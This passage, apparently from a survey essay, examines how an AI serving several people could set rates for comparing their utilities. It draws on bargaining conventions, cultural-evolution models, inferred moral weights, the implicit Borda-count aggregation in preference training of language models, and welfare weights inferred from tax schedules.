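Suppose Adam and Eve have agreed to multiply Eve's utilities by 2 to convert them into Adam's. Adam then gets to know Susanne, and they agree to multiply his utilities by 2 to convert them into hers. Eve's utilities should then be multiplied by 2 × 2 = 4 to convert them into Susanne's. But Eve and Susanne have also spent time together without Adam, and they have agreed to multiply by 3.

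None of the three pairs has made a mistake, and each rate works well for the two people who use it. But an AI serving all three people with a shared objective needs one weight per person, and no set of weights produces rates of 2, 2 and 3. If the AI spreads the discrepancy evenly, it gets rates of about 1.82, 1.82 and 3.30, which are consistent with one another but which no pair agreed to. The problem grows quickly with the size of the group. Ten people form 45 pairs, but a single scale for ten people allows only nine independent rates.

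Narens and Skyrms think the three could resolve this by talking. If Adam and Eve keep their rate, they only have to decide where Susanne belongs on their common scale, which they can do by repeatedly averaging three opinions. If all three meet at once, each pair has six numbers to reconcile, two from their own views and four from converting through the third person. The same sort of accommodation still works, for any finite number of people. In a large group, though, people may not know one another's constants and may never notice that their rates are inconsistent.

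More data would not necessarily help an AI here. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) gives an example with four types of people arranged in a circle, each of whom can compare only themselves and their two neighbours. Everyone believes that the next person round would be better off than they are, even with one unit less. No two people disagree about a comparison that both can make. Together, these beliefs imply that the first person with 9 units is worse off than the second with 8, who is worse off than the third with 7, who is worse off than the fourth with 6, who is worse off than the first with 5, so the first person would be better off with 5 units than with 9.

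These comparisons concern how well off people are, not their units, but the difficulty is the same. Pivato proves that local comparisons fit together if they meet a consistency condition and overlap enough. Roughly, it must be possible to shrink any such circle to a point by removing one person at a time, and at each step somebody must be able to compare the people on either side of the gap. An AI that learns from households that never meet has nobody to make those comparisons.

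### How much of a rate is convention?

Narens and Skyrms go further in their 2020 book, *The Pursuit of Happiness*. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*, quote them as holding that comparisons have "a moral status rather than a factual one". This claim is much stronger than the 2018 model can support, because the model shows only that people could come to agree without a fact to guide them, not that there is no fact.

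Some comparisons do look plainly true. Bykvist and Gustafsson (2023), in a review also titled *The Pursuit of Happiness*, point out that if one person loves Marmite and another hates it, the first wants it more. Some comparisons of differences follow from cases like this. Suppose Adam likes Marmite and is neutral about margarine, while Eve hates Marmite and likes margarine as much as Adam likes Marmite. Then the difference between the two spreads must matter more to Eve than to Adam. An AI could use such cases to rule out absurd rates, but to decide who does the dishes it must choose between 1.67 and 2.33, and such cases would rarely help with that.

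Luce also came to think that comparisons were possible, at least for some people. Luce (2010), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility for 2 of 3 types of people*, starts from how the utilities of two things combine when a person receives both. For some people, the utilities may add up. For others, utility has a ceiling, and two gifts that would each take them halfway to it would together take them only three quarters of the way. The ceiling provides a natural unit, and Luce suggests treating two such people as equally well off when they are the same fraction of the way to their ceilings. People of a third type have a limit on how bad losses can get, which also provides a unit.

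Luce would find out someone's type by offering them a choice between two coin tosses, one for 160 or 50 and the other for 140 or 70. Both average 105. People with a ceiling prefer the safer toss, people with a floor prefer the riskier one, and anyone who is indifferent has no natural unit and can't be compared with others. When Luce restated the idea in *Inherent individual differences in utility*, it was still unknown whether real people fall into these types. Even if they do, treating everyone's ceiling as equally high is a stipulation, much like scoring everyone's best option as 1.

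Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a common unit in people's preferences. In the simplest case, one more unit of some good adds the same amount to a person's utility whatever else they have. If this is true of the same good for everyone, that good can serve as the common unit. Caradonna and Raines extend the idea to more abstract changes and find that people's preferences often allow several units. For preferences over gambles, they show that Harsanyi's sum, the 0-to-1 scoring and the Nash product all amount to adding up utilities in a common unit, and differ only in which unit they use. Choosing among the units requires further economic or moral reasons. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that any of these units measures what people feel.

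Browning and Veit hope that biology will settle the matter. People have similar brains and a shared evolutionary history, so there may be facts about how intense one person's experience is compared with another's, even if we can't yet measure them. If so, an AI might not need conventions to compare people's interests.

### Scales carried by stories

Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, doubts that biology gives everyone the same utility scale. Schulz uses "utility" to mean how strongly people value things, including their moral commitments as well as their pleasures. Everything may matter mildly to one person and intensely to another.

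The case for a shared scale compares minds with livers. Human livers all work in much the same way because we have common ancestors and natural selection weeds out livers that work badly. Wanting things also matters for survival, so perhaps evolution gave us all the same scale for it. Schulz objects that even a small amount of natural variation may be too much. Most leaves on a sugar maple are about 4.5 inches across, but some are 3 and others 6, and a difference of that size between two people's scales would double the comparison rate. Schulz adds that selection may not favour a single solution. Tibetan highlanders, for example, seem to produce haemoglobin differently from other people. Above all, humans evolved to learn much of what they value from the people around them, and may learn how strongly to value it in the same way.

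Schulz thinks that stories, songs and rituals teach people a utility scale. A child who hears that pain is unavoidable and pleasure rare learns a different zero point from one who hears that life should be free of pain. Advice to avoid anything slightly uncomfortable teaches a different unit from advice to ignore everything short of serious harm. The same stories usually teach practical skills too, so a utility scale can spread because the skills taught with it are useful.

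To illustrate this, Schulz wrote a simulation in which ten families settle a new area. One of 100 numbered farming practices is best, but nobody knows which. Each family starts with a random practice and a random utility scale, also numbered up to 100. The family whose practice is closest to the best one provides the society's founding myth, which teaches both its practice and its utility scale.

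Families that farm better are more likely to have children. A practice 20 steps from the best gives a fitness of 0.8, for instance, and one 50 steps away gives 0.5. The utility scale has no effect on this. Children copy both traits from their parents with small random errors, then move towards the myth as they grow up. For the utility scale, the rule is

new scale = old scale + d × (1 − b) × (myth's scale − old scale),

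where b is how attached people are to what they already have, and d is how closely they learn the scale along with the farming. Suppose the myth teaches a scale of 75 and a child starts at 40. With b at 0.5 and d at 1, the child ends up at 57.5. With d at 0.1, the child reaches only 41.75. Over the generations, the farming part of the myth improves, but its utility scale never changes.

Within each society, the scales soon converge. In one run they ended up between 70 and 80, and in another between 25 and 35, only because of which family happened to provide the myth. Schulz also found that the scales stayed close together even when d was fairly small. Under the rule, with d at 0.1, each generation moves only a twentieth of the way toward the myth, but that is enough to keep the long-run standard deviation to about three points.

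As with Adam and Eve, the convergence is built in, because everyone moves towards a fixed number. But the simulation also shows that a scale can spread through a whole society without benefiting anyone, and that two societies in similar surroundings can end up with very different scales.

### What an AI could learn from the stories

If Schulz is right, an AI would need to convert between the scales of people from different societies, but perhaps not between those of people who grew up in the same society, because their scales would already be similar. But Schulz assumes that a person's scale does not affect their behaviour, so no record of choices could reveal it. Measured differences in what people in different countries judge fair could not reveal it either, since those differences show up in judgments and choices. Schulz suggests studying writing, myths and art instead.

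A language model trained on a society's literature has plenty of this evidence, but it would be hard to interpret. In the Bible, Jacob tears his clothes in grief and refuses to be comforted. A society that tells this story may be teaching people to feel grief more intensely, or only to show it more openly. Schulz accepts that people may learn only how to express their feelings, but thinks it plausible that they also learn how intensely to feel them. An AI that mistook more open expression for more intense feeling would give extra weight to people from demonstrative cultures, and their later behavior would not reveal the error.

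Schulz's examples raise a further problem. People who follow advice to avoid anything slightly uncomfortable will behave differently from people who don't, and an AI could detect that difference. But their behavior, like any other choice, would show only how a person weighs discomfort against their own other goals, so the AI could not check the part of the lesson that would give it a comparison rate.

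### An experiment nobody has run

Narens and Skyrms prove a theorem, and Schulz runs a simulation with arbitrary numbers. Neither model is based on field data, but Narens and Luce proposed a way to test whether people's comparisons correspond to a fact.

The experiment needs three people. Each pair spends time together without the third until they agree about whose preferences are stronger. The researchers then work out the three rates and check whether two of them multiply to give the third, as they should if the rates measure something real. For example, if the first two rates are both 2, the third should be 4. Narens and Luce expected the rates to fail this test. Their only evidence was the common experience of introducing two friends who seem bound to get along and finding that they don't, which could have many other causes. As Narens and Skyrms say, the hard part is finding suitable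 trios.

If three people's rates didn't multiply correctly, the cause might be noise in their estimates, or a pair might still be adjusting its rate. Researchers would have to measure each rate more than once and show that the mismatch was larger than the noise. Rates that did multiply correctly would be even harder to interpret, because the three people may be tracking a fact about how much each of them wants things, or they may have grown up with the same stories. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by comparing trios from one society with trios from two. On Schulz's account, people from the same society should start out close to agreement. Trios from two societies would have more to negotiate, and so more chances to end up with rates that don't multiply correctly.

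An AI assistant could collect this evidence in ordinary use. If Adam and Eve used it at home, Adam and Susanne at work, and Eve and Susanne at their running club, it could estimate all three rates, as long as it had not suggested any of them.

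## Recovering weights from fairness choices

Suppose Ada can do a favour worth 10 units of welfare to her brother or one worth 15 units to a stranger, and she helps her brother. Unless she made a mistake, she gives his welfare more than one and a half times the weight she gives the stranger's. An assistant that watched her make more choices like this, with different amounts at stake, could estimate the ratio more precisely. This works only because the example states what each favour is worth in a unit that applies to both people.

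Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, modelled how children might learn whose interests count, and how much, by watching adults make choices of this kind. They suggest that machines could learn human values in the same way.

### Weights from a handful of choices

In the model, person i judges an outcome by

Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ) × Rᵢ + γᵢ × Σⱼ αᵢⱼRⱼ.

R is the welfare each person gets, γᵢ is how much person i cares about other people, and αᵢⱼ is the weight i places on person j. Someone with γ = 0 is entirely selfish. The ratio of αᵢⱼ to αᵢₖ is the comparison rate i applies between j and k.

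People in the model make mistakes. The probability that someone chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × U), so choices between options with similar U are almost random, and a higher β means fewer errors. A learner can then use Bayes' rule to shift belief towards whichever theory made the observed choice more likely.

Suppose β is 1, γ is counted as part of the weights, and the assistant is considering two theories of Ada's choice. Either she gives both people a weight of 0.5, or she gives her brother 0.6 and the stranger 0.3. The first theory implies an 8 per cent chance that she helps her brother, and the second implies 82 per cent. If the two seemed equally likely beforehand, her single choice to help him raises the probability of the second to 92 per cent.

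Learning a separate weight for every pair would take far too long, because even 20 people form 380 ordered pairs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead build the weights from relationships. Besides the self, their categories are kin, in-group, people in general, people who do each other favours, and members of a wider cooperative community. If Ada's brother is also in her in-group, his weight is the sum of the weights she gives to kin, to the in-group and to people in general, plus an extra amount for any personal attachment. An assistant that has learned these few numbers can predict how she would treat a cousin who has never come up.

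The model also assumes that people's weights vary around an average for their group, and the learner estimates both the group averages and each person's weights. The group average is the closest thing in the model to a cultural rate. It helps the learner estimate weights for people it has rarely observed, as *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) found with answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. But it also distorts the estimates for unusual people by pulling them toward the average. If Tom's group gives kin an average weight of 0.6, his own few choices suggest 0.2, and the learner trusts both equally, it will estimate his weight as 0.4.

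Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on 20 simulated people in two groups. The learner observed up to 2,000 decisions, most of them by its own relatives and in-group. It soon had good estimates for these people, but its estimates for the other group remained uncertain. It was given everyone's family ties and group membership at the start, so it did not have to infer the boundaries between cultures.

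The learner also knew how much welfare was at stake for everyone, in what the paper calls a shared currency. The weights it inferred depend on this assumption. If the brother's 10 units were really 20 on a scale that fitted both people, equal weights would predict Ada's choice 92 per cent of the time, and the assistant would have no reason to think she favours her family. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that people may treat some values as impossible to exchange, and that their model can't represent rewards in proportion to merit or effort.

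Even with a perfect set of weights, an AI would still need a way to combine everyone's U into a shared objective. If it added them up, people with many relatives would count for more, because their welfare appears in each relative's total as well as their own. Suppose everyone gives themselves a weight of 1 and each sibling 0.2. Someone with four siblings would then count for 1.8, compared with 1 for an only child.

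### How weights pass between generations

In the model, children who have worked out other people's weights acquire their own partly by moving towards the weights of people they value. A child starts out attached to one caregiver and copies the caregiver's weights. If these favour the in-group, the child begins to value its other members, and so to copy them too. The stronger the attachment to the caregiver, the closer the child's weights stay to the caregiver's rather than the group average. But copying only mixes existing weights, so it can't explain how a society comes to care about people it used to ignore.

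Learners therefore also adjust their weights to fit their feelings about particular people. Someone who gives outsiders almost no weight and then befriends one can remove the conflict by giving more weight to people in general.

In the simulations, everyone starts out favouring kin and in-group, and some people in each generation form a new attachment. When 5 per cent do so and choose these friends at random, the weights change very little. At 15 per cent, impartial weights take over after many generations, and at 25 per cent they dominate after three. But when people mostly befriend those they already interact with, impartial weights take about ten generations to dominate, even at 25 per cent. Without the adjustment to feelings, the weights hardly change. Once a society has become impartial, new friendships within the in-group don't reverse the change, although hatred of a particular person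 can narrow an individual's weights.

These weights depend on who meets whom, whereas Binmore's indices settle at values that depend on which bargains are available. An AI could observe the same number in either case, but it would need to know which process produced the number to predict whether it would still be accurate in thirty years.

### Learning a policymaker's rule

Kleiman-Weiner's learner takes for granted that people add up weighted welfare. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, try to learn the rule as well as the weights, from a policymaker's past decisions. They assume that the policymaker maximises a weighted power mean,

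M = (Σᵢ wᵢuᵢᵖ)^(1/p),

where uᵢ is person i's utility and the weights wᵢ sum to one. With p = 1 this is a weighted utilitarian average. At p = 0 it becomes a weighted version of the Nash product, and as p falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person matters. Given a choice between utilities of (3, 0) and (1, 1) for two people with equal weights, a utilitarian picks the first and an egalitarian picks the second.

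In one learning task, the program gets everyone's utility from each past decision and a score for how good the policymaker thought it was. In the other, more realistic task, it gets only which of two decisions the policymaker preferred.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove that a program can learn either way from a manageable number of examples. If it knows the weights and only has to find p, the number of comparisons it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so going from 10 people to 1,000 would take about three times as many. If it has to learn the weights too, the bound on that number grows as d log d for d people, and the same increase in people multiplies the bound by about 300. If a random quarter of the comparisons are wrong, the bound is roughly four times as high. Pardeshi and colleagues concede that running the algorithm for a whole country could take too much computation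 to be practical.

They tested the method on data from an American charity that passes on donated food. An earlier project had estimated how 18 people connected with the charity valued the hundreds of organisations that might receive a donation. They simulated the policymaker, using random weights and setting p at 2.72 or −1.62. The algorithm recovered these settings more accurately with more data and less noise. Because the policymaker was simulated, the test shows that the method can work, but not what rule the charity itself follows.

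It also takes comparable utilities as an input. Suppose a policymaker picks (1, 1) over (3, 0), which looks egalitarian. If the second person's utilities were recorded in units a third of the size, the same choice would be (1, 3) over (3, 0), which a utilitarian would also make. The learned weights also depend on the units. Doubling one person's recorded utilities halves their weight relative to everyone else's when p is 1, and roughly triples it when p is −1.62, without changing how well the model fits any decision. Pardeshi and colleagues list errors in the estimated utilities as a limitation, but this problem would remain even with perfect estimates, because each person's unit is arbitrary.

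Binmore's proportional rule with unequal indices doesn't fit the formula either, because the weights stop mattering at the egalitarian extreme. To make it fit, someone would first have to divide the utilities by the indices, which requires already knowing the indices.

### One split, several explanations

Suppose a spectator, who divides money between other people and keeps none of it, gives Adam 40 and Eve 60 out of 100. At least four explanations fit:

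- The spectator maximises ln(Adam's money) + 1.5 × ln(Eve's money), giving Eve a weight of 1.5.
- The spectator gives them equal weights, but thinks Eve's utility rises 1.5 times as steeply with money.
- The spectator follows the proportional rule, with gains in the ratio 2 to 3.
- The spectator gives Eve the first 20 and then shares the rest equally.

We can rule out some of these explanations by changing the budget. The table shows the amounts each one predicts, with Adam's first, when each unit for Eve uses 2 units of the budget and, separately, when the original budget grows to 1,000.

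| Explanation | Eve's units cost 2 | Budget of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Eve's weight is 1.5 | 40 and 30 | 400 and 600 |
| Eve's utility is 1.5 times as steep | 40 and 30 | 400 and 600 |
| Gains in the ratio 2 to 3 | 25 and 37.5 | 400 and 600 |
| Eve gets 20, then equal shares | 20 and 40 | 490 and 510 |

The first two rows agree for every budget because 1.5 × ln(Eve's money) is the same expression whether the 1.5 is a moral weight or the steepness of Eve's utility. A program that observes how people divide money can learn the product of weight and steepness, but not how much of the product is weight.

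Even the product depends on the shape of the utility function. The figure of 1.5 comes from using logarithmic utility. If utility is the square root of money, the same split implies 1.22, and if it is −1 divided by money, 2.25. A second budget would reveal the shape if the spectator were perfectly consistent, but people aren't. Suppose the spectator answers 26 and 37 when Eve's units cost 2. This could be a slightly careless use of the proportional rule, or the choice of a utilitarian who assumes very sharply curved utilities and puts a weight of about 58 on Eve.

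Experiments on generosity have a similar problem. When people divide a fixed sum with a stranger, giving more also narrows the gap as long as the giver still has more, so generosity looks the same as a dislike of inequality. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, separated the two motives by varying all the payoffs at random. For example, someone who will get 2 either way might choose whether the other person gets 3 or 5. A generous person picks 5, while someone who hates being behind picks 3.

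After comparing 526 possible utility functions, Stanley and colleagues found that most people give some weight to a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much to their own. People also disliked being ahead more than being behind, yet when they predicted other people's choices, they expected the reverse. An AI that learned from people's predictions of one another would therefore get different weights from one that learned from their actual choices.

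### Telling desert from need

The table doesn't show why Eve gets more at any budget. The 1.5 in the first row might reflect an illness or her doing more of the work. The 20 in the last row might pay for her medicine, repay a debt, or match what she could get without Adam. Reasons of need, desert and bargaining power can all lead to the same division of any budget.

To separate the possible reasons for a split, researchers have to change the facts of the case. They could tell one group of spectators that Eve is ill and worked longer than Adam, and another group only that she is ill. If the first group gives Eve more and the second splits the money equally, her extra share came from her work. But each comparison tests one reason in one setting, and spectators may assume facts they weren't told.

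Assumptions can help too. If a claim based on need ends once Eve has what she needs, while desert entitles her to a share of whatever is available, then giving her 510 out of 1,000 suggests need and giving her 600 suggests desert. But some claims based on desert also end, as a debt does once Adam has paid it. A program could instead assume that money is worth the same to everybody and treat the rest of the difference as weight, as economists often do when they infer weights from taxes. This is close to Harsanyi's assumption that people are fundamentally alike, and we can't test it by looking at people's choices.

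A program might also consider the relationship between the people involved. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) used stories about pairs of people who eat together and might share food. Participants inferred that someone wanted a food more if getting it had taken more effort. But they drew different conclusions about desires and costs from the same act depending on how close the two people were. If Adam leaves Eve the last slice of pizza, she may be hungrier than he is, or he may just be fond of her. An assistant that ignores the relationship could easily conclude that she is hungrier when he is only being affectionate.

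The most direct approach is to ask about desert and benefit separately. Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness*, asked online participants 55 questions each about fictional defendants based on American criminal records. Some questions were about which of two defendants deserved leniency more, and others were about which would benefit more from the decision they received. The answers give separate estimates of desert and benefit, which a 40–60 split can't provide. But the participants took race and gender into account, along with age and criminal history, so an AI that learned desert from such answers might also learn their prejudices.

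### The rate hidden in preference training

Developers who train language models on human feedback also combine many people's preferences, usually without choosing a rate. They ask annotators which of two answers to the same prompt is better, then use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They train the language model to produce answers that score highly. They usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between the two answers' scores.

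Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators disagree, a reward model's scores rank answers by their Borda count, the average chance that an answer beats another one picked at random. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it.

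The Borda count implies a rate for comparing people's interests. It replaces each annotator's utility for an answer with the answer's place in that annotator's ranking, then averages the places. Moving up one place in Mira's ranking therefore counts as much as moving up one place in Tom's, however much either of them cares.

In the cleaning dispute, Mira's and Tom's original rankings give "Mira cleans" and "Tom cleans" 3 points each, so they tie. Adding the dog option changes the result, as it did with the 0-to-1 scores. If Mira ranks the dog just below having Tom clean, and Tom ranks it last, "Tom cleans" gets 5 points and "Mira cleans" gets 4, so Tom gets the job. Mira can also win without the dog by pretending to prefer a dirty bathroom to cleaning it herself, which gives "Tom cleans" 3 points and "Mira cleans" 2. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport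 their preferences in this way.

Language models produce many irrelevant options. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a set of candidate answers often contains many near-copies of the same answer, and that adding more can change the scores of the others. If ten wordings of one answer fall between Mira's first and second choices, the gap between those choices grows by ten places, although her preference between them is no stronger. One remedy is to give less weight to answers with many near-copies, but developers then have to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

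A majority with weak preferences can also outvote a minority with strong ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college adviser whose users are mostly well off and would rather not hear about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer American students. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit from hearing about it and the other 20 per cent gain 50. The average gain is 9.2 units, but training would still make the adviser mention the grant less.

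Real annotators are not perfectly consistent, so their choices carry some information about how strongly they prefer an answer. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that larger differences in utility make choices more consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers an answer by 1 unit chooses it 73 per cent of the time, and someone who prefers it by 50 units chooses it practically every time. These are 23 and 50 percentage points above an even chance, so caring fifty times as much gives only about twice the influence. In the college example, annotators would now choose the grant information in 42 per cent of comparisons, so it would still lose.

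This effect makes consistency the common unit for comparing annotators' preferences. An annotator who hesitates over everything has less influence than a decisive one, even if the hesitant annotator cares more. Some developers discard even the information about consistency by recording only the majority's choice for each pair.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes ordinary reward learning as a potential "hidden social welfare function". It adds that direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, has the same problem because it also lacks a theory of whose preferences count.

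A model trained this way could still learn culturally evolved rates, because some prompts are about fairness. An annotator who prefers a reply telling Tom to clean expresses a view about how to compare Tom's interests with Mira's, and may have picked it up from the surrounding culture. The model should learn such a view fairly well when annotators share it, but when two cultures disagree, what it learns depends on how many annotators the developer hired from each.

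### Asking how strongly people care

Some recent work tries to measure the strength of preferences directly. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) had five labellers state how much they would pay for one answer over another, across more than 25,000 pairs. This took them 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing, and training on the amounts reduced the mean squared error by 56 per cent compared with training on choices alone. The paper acknowledges the danger of normalising different labellers' amounts incorrectly. A rich labeller may offer more than a poor one for the same improvement, so adding up the offers would let their wealth set the rate for comparing their interests.

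Another option is to ask each annotator more questions. With one comparison per annotator, a population that doesn't care which of two answers it gets looks the same as one evenly split between passionate supporters and opponents. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to distinguish them, under certain assumptions about people's preferences, and that the time people take to answer can also indicate strength of preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a less encouraging result, that pairwise choices can't identify the different types of annotator and that developers need rankings of at least three answers.

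*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) shows that one question per person can be enough to estimate total welfare, in a model where utility depends linearly on an option's features. An objective that penalises inequality needs more than one question per person, because it depends on how much utilities vary as well as on their average.

A theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues states that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons, even with unlimited data. The positive results are consistent with this theorem because they assume more about people's utilities or about the errors in their answers. Halpern and colleagues give bounds on how much welfare a developer could lose by relying on comparisons, but these bounds also assume that everyone's utilities lie on the same scale from 0 to 1.

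### Choosing without comparing utilities

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) takes the opposite approach to *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, which Procaccia co-wrote the same year. Like Mira's and Tom's units, the scale of rewards inferred from someone's behaviour is arbitrary, so adding up several people's rewards doesn't settle which policy an AI should choose. Alamdari and colleagues therefore look for methods that give the same answer however anyone's rewards are scaled.

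They score a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. If Adam prefers a policy to 80 per cent of the alternatives, it scores 0.8 for him, whatever unit he uses to measure his preferences. An AI can add up these scores, which gives a Borda count over an infinite number of options. It can also use quantile fairness, which looks for a policy whose lowest score from anyone is as high as possible. In their experiments, this option was especially appealing for its fairness. A third method spreads veto power evenly, so that 60 per cent of the people can together rule out about 60 per cent of the policies.

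All three methods avoid comparing units of utility, but each still involves a choice about how much each person counts. Adding up the scores treats a rise from 0.7 to 0.8 as equally important for Adam and for Eve, even if it saves Eve from bankruptcy and gets Adam a slightly nicer office. Quantile fairness treats a score of 0.8 for Adam as equal to a score of 0.8 for Eve, and the veto method gives everyone the same share of the vetoes. The scores also depend on which policies are possible, so adding many policies that Eve hates would raise her score for all the rest.

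An AI built this way would not use the rates that a society already applies. If all of Mira and Tom's neighbours had come to treat one of her units as worth three of his, the AI would choose the same policy as if they had never compared the two.

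## Weights implied by taxes and cost-benefit rules

A government can't set an income tax without comparing people's interests. If it taxes a pound of a surgeon's income but not a pound of a cleaner's, it acts as though the cleaner's pound mattered more. Parties fight elections over tax and the outcome binds everyone, so a tax schedule may be the closest thing a society has to a written record of its comparison rates. Economists have inferred welfare weights from tax schedules since at least the 1970s. If societies hold rates that an AI could copy, tax schedules are a sensible place to look for them.

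### Solving a tax schedule backwards

Tax theorists normally start with welfare weights, each being the value of one extra dollar for someone with a given income, and work out the best tax schedule. The inverse-optimum method reverses this by assuming that the existing schedule is the best available by some weighted sum of people's gains, then solving for the weights.

The calculation depends on what it costs a government to make someone a dollar better off. The cost is rarely exactly a dollar, because people respond to taxes. If the government cuts taxes by $1 for people who earn about $20,000, some who earn slightly more will work less in order to qualify, and some who earn slightly less will work more. Hendren (2014), in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, writes the cost as

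g(y) = 1 + FE(y),

where y is income and FE, the fiscal externality, is the revenue the government loses when people change what they earn. FE is negative if their responses bring in revenue. If the schedule is the best available, then

weight(y) / g(y) = the same number at every income.

If a dollar of public money would do more good at one income level than at another, the government could improve matters by moving money to the level where it does more good.

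Hendren combined all US income tax returns for 2012 with earlier estimates of how people respond to taxes. Giving low earners an extra dollar through tax credits costs the government about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to get more credit. Giving top earners an extra dollar through lower tax rates costs about $0.65, because the lower rates lead them to earn more, and they pay tax on the extra income. So $100 of public money can buy $87 of benefit for low earners or $154 for top earners. A government that considers its tax schedule the best available must value these two benefits equally, which means counting a dollar for low earners 1.77 times as much as a dollar for top earners.

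The weights depend on how people respond to taxes, so 1.77 is not simply the American rate. If taxes had no effect on behaviour, every weight would be 1, whatever Americans thought about fairness. The weights also depend on the shape of the income distribution. Below about $43,000, more of the people who respond to a narrowly targeted tax cut lower their earnings than raise them, which makes the cut more expensive and pushes the weight above 1. Above that income, the pattern reverses.

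Hendren's weights can be treated as exchange rates, without assuming that the government was trying to maximise anything. By making taxes less progressive, the government could turn $1 for the poor into about $1.77 for the rich. The 3-to-2 ratio in Binmore's meeting game was the same sort of rate. Any tax schedule has such rates, provided that no change to it would benefit everyone, and Hendren's method will convert them into weights even if lobbyists wrote the schedule. The weights express someone's values only if the schedule was chosen to promote people's welfare.

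### From dollars to utility

A weight on dollars, like a spectator's split, reflects both the rate used to compare people's utility and how much utility a dollar gives each person. Suppose utility is the logarithm of income, so that a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. If a planner gave equal weight to the utility of a rich household and a household with a tenth of its income, she would count the poor household's dollar ten times as heavily. A planner who counts it only 1.77 times as heavily must be giving each unit of the rich household's utility more than five times the weight of the poor household's.

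This helps reconcile two US studies that seem to disagree. Hendren's weights are generally lower for people with higher incomes. Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2024), in *The Welfare of Nations*, find weights that mostly rise with income and are highest for the richest. Hendren weights dollars, whereas Le Grand and colleagues weight utilities. They also cover an earlier period, 1995 to 2007, and take account of capital taxes, consumption taxes and public debt.

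Le Grand and colleagues find that the weights in France are highest for people with low incomes, fall as income rises, and increase again towards the top. They also simulated the taxes that the United States would choose if it adopted the French weights. In the simulation, the US Gini coefficient for wealth, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 100 per cent when one person owns everything, fell from 78 to 63 per cent, compared with 68 per cent in France. An AI that learned its weights from French taxes would therefore recommend a very different tax system for the United States.

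A comparison between countries can go wrong if people respond to taxes differently in each. Bargain, Dolls and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing Inequality Aversion across Countries When Labor Supply Responses Differ*, therefore estimated the responses of childless single people separately for 17 EU countries and the United States. They summarised each country's weights by a single number, γ, making the value of an extra euro proportional to

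1 / (disposable income)^γ.

When γ is 0, a euro counts the same for everyone. When it is 1, someone with twice the income gets half the weight, and as γ grows without limit, only the poorest count. Estimates of γ were among the lowest for Southern Europe and the United States, and among the highest for the Nordic countries and some of their continental neighbours.

Those differences between countries depend on what governments believed. When Bargain and colleagues assumed that policymakers ignored the effect of taxes on work, the countries looked much more alike. A generous benefit for people without jobs implies great concern for the poor if its designers knew it would discourage work, and less concern if they didn't. An AI would need to know both what officials enacted and what they expected it to do.

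Better data on behaviour would improve the cost estimates but would not supply those beliefs. Isaak and Jessen (2026) argue in *Measuring Redistributive Preferences Implicit in Tax Policy* that the usual formulas make restrictive assumptions about how people respond. In their study of Germany, they instead simulate how couples jointly decide how much each partner will work.

### Which year's values?

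Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, applied the method to American federal taxes from 1979 to 2010. They assumed an elasticity of taxable income of 0.3, which means taxable income rises by 0.3 per cent when the share people keep of each extra dollar rises by 1 per cent. On a scale where the average weight is 1, the top 1 per cent of earners had a weight above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010, but a much lower weight in 1980. Congress cut the top tax rate on earnings from 50 to 28 per cent between 1980 and 1990.

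The choice of year makes a practical difference. Lockwood and Weinzierl asked how much economic growth Americans would have given up to have everyone's income grow at the same rate. With the weights from 2010, the answer is 4.3 per cent of the growth since 1980. With the weights from 1980, it is about three times as much. The two tax schedules are consistent with Americans coming to care less about inequality, but also with Congress fixing a tax code that had reflected the same values badly.

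Even a weight of 0.6 is surprisingly high. If utility is logarithmic, an extra dollar for the average household in the top 1 per cent, which had an income of $1,364,000 in 2007, is worth only 3.9 per cent of what it is worth to the median family. Lockwood and Weinzierl conclude that three plausible beliefs can't all be true: that tax policy reflects the public's values, that the public roughly agrees with economists about how strongly people respond to taxes, and that the public puts very little value on an extra dollar for the richest.

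The first and third beliefs can hold only if the public thinks that the elasticity is 1.0 or more. The best available estimates run from 0.12 to 0.40, and Lockwood and Weinzierl found no evidence that the public thinks it is as high as 1.0. In surveys, a substantial majority of Americans say that high earners should pay more tax, and only a minority think that officials or policy respond to the average citizen, which makes the first belief the weakest of the three. But Lockwood and Weinzierl's own survey suggested that people's answers depend on what information they receive, so the tax code may still reflect what Americans would want if they knew more about it.

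If the first belief is false, an AI that copied the weights would be learning how much influence rich people have and presenting it as public opinion. Power would then affect the weights more directly than it does through the gradual drift in Binmore's theory.

### Weights that nobody campaigned for

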